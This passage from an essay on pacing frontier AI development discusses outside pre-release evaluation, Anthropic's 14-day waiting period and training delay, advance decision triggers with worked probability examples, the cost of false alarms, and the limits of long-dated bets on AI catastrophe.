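Outside evaluators cost more, and how useful they are depends on what powers they have. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal under which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would have to evaluate models before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and a company could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. The rule would do little unless CAISI had enough staff to keep up. Anthropic's June proposal would give the government power to block or delay dangerous models, according to Quartz (2026).

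#### What a waiting period would cost

Anthropic has also begun to slow itself down. On 30 November it announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that its CEO, Amodei, had recommended waiting 60 to 90 days.

The time a company loses by waiting depends on how much the new model would have sped up research. If it would have doubled the pace, the company spends 14 days doing with the old model what it could have done in seven with the new one, so it loses seven days.

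| Effect of the new model on research | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from 60 days | Delay from 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Five times as fast | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

A waiting period does little harm if fears of self-improving AI are exaggerated, and slows research most if they are justified. But a 14-day wait delays research by at most 14 days per model, however fast AI becomes. It helps only if people use the time to test the model.

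Anthropic also postponed the start of training its next model from November to January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this delay of at least six weeks very substantial, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that slows down alone could lose its lead, so Amodei wants Congress to bind all of them.

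Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. That is a good reason for a government to set the limits and for outsiders to check them, but it doesn't show that the limits are a bad idea. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that a federal law on frontier AI should be a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits.

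Some decisions are permanent. A company that delays releasing a model can still release it later, but it can't recall the model once the public has downloaded it. Laws are often harder to repeal than lawmakers expect, so a rule based on an uncertain forecast should have an expiry date.

### Setting triggers in advance

The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg reviewed the 1976 flu programme for the government. They criticised officials for making a single decision to produce the vaccine and give it to everyone. Officials could have made the vaccine, stored it and set a point at which to reconsider, such as the first signs that the virus was spreading.

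A trigger for AI needs to specify an observation, a date and an action. It also needs to specify a result that would lower the estimate, because otherwise the plan can only escalate. Lawfare quotes Amodei saying that the search for evidence of danger must be honest enough to turn up "evidence of a lack of danger".

| Deadline | Raises the estimate | Lowers the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2027 | Evaluators find that AI has doubled the pace of progress at a second company | Evaluators with full access there find a speed-up below 1.3 times |
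| 31 December 2027 | An AI does Epoch AI's real work to the standard of an employee | The best AI still needs a person to redo most of it |
| 31 December 2028 | A leading company runs its programming for three months with AI alone | Leading companies still need programmers for work that AI can't do |

Suppose a charity gives an early arrival a 15% chance, below its 20% threshold for buying the safeguard. It thinks the evaluators' finding in the first row has a 60% chance of appearing by June if AI is near and a 20% chance if it isn't. The finding would raise the charity's estimate to 35%, and it should then buy the safeguard. If the finding doesn't appear by June, the estimate falls to 8% and the charity shouldn't buy it.

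Waiting can be better even for a charity that is already above the threshold. If its estimate is 25%, buying the safeguard now has an expected gain of 25% × 5 − 1, or 0.25. If it waits until June, there is a 30% chance that the finding appears and raises its estimate to 50%, which would raise the expected gain from buying to 1.5. If it buys only in that case, the expected gain from waiting is 30% × 1.5, or 0.45. But the safeguard may do less good if it starts later. If waiting cut the share of harm it prevents from 25% to below about 18%, the charity should buy now.

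The time needed to prepare therefore matters as much as the probability. A trigger that gives six months' warning comes too late for a safeguard that takes 18 months to build. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares lawmakers to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If legislatures are that slow, they should write the conditions for stricter rules into law before anyone meets them, so that the rules can take effect without another vote.

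Another year of data may not make forecasts much more certain. In response to a reader's question, the AI Futures Project said that a year of new data should, on average, reduce its uncertainty about when the Automated Coder will arrive. But it said the uncertainty could grow if progress looked slower, because the possible dates would be spread over more years.

A vague trigger for action is little better than none. Anthropic has said it will delay its next model further if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security in January. This commitment sets a date, but outsiders can't check whether the company has good reasons to be satisfied.

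### The cost of false alarms

Anyone who uses a 20% threshold should expect many false alarms. If someone prepares whenever the chance of an event is exactly 20%, and judges the chances correctly, then four times out of five the event won't happen. They have to accept those false alarms in order to be ready when it does.

False alarms can make people ignore later warnings. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed more people in areas with more false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12 to 29%. But when Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed people in South Carolina after two hurricanes had threatened and missed the state in 1996, they found that false alarms had little influence on decisions to evacuate.

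Neither result applies neatly to AI, because people in tornado country hear many warnings and soon learn whether each was right. But the calculation should still include lost trust. If a false alarm adds a loss of 0.5 in credibility, the threshold for the safeguard rises from 20% to about 27%.

Stating a probability may reduce the damage from false alarms. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had people decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a forecast and advice that was sometimes wrong. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference, but people followed the advice more often and made better decisions when the forecast included the probability of freezing. Similarly, if AGI hasn't arrived by January 2028, "AGI by 2027" will look like a false alarm, but "a 25% chance by the end of 2027" won't. A forecaster who only says 25% is hard to prove wrong, however,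 so they should also give probabilities for events whose outcomes will be known sooner.

### Why bets settle less than they seem to

Forecasters who bet on their predictions lose money on false alarms. But as with bets on interest rates, the winnings would be useless after extinction and hardly needed if AI made everyone rich, so a person who expects disaster has to be paid up front. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky and paid him $100. If AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation.

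If Yudkowsky could otherwise earn 2% a year after inflation, $100 would grow to about $129 by then. So the bet is worth taking if he thinks the chance of having to repay the $200 is less than 65%, meaning the chance that AI ends the world first is more than 35%. Caplan has to trust him to pay thirteen years later, and few people would do that with a stranger or for a large sum.

It is easier to bet on something that should happen earlier, such as a company replacing its programmers, as long as both sides agree in advance who will judge the result. Even then, a bet doesn't always reveal what someone believes, because it can serve as insurance, as AI shares can for people who fear losing their jobs. An Anthropic employee whose savings are in company shares might bet against rapid progress while expecting it.
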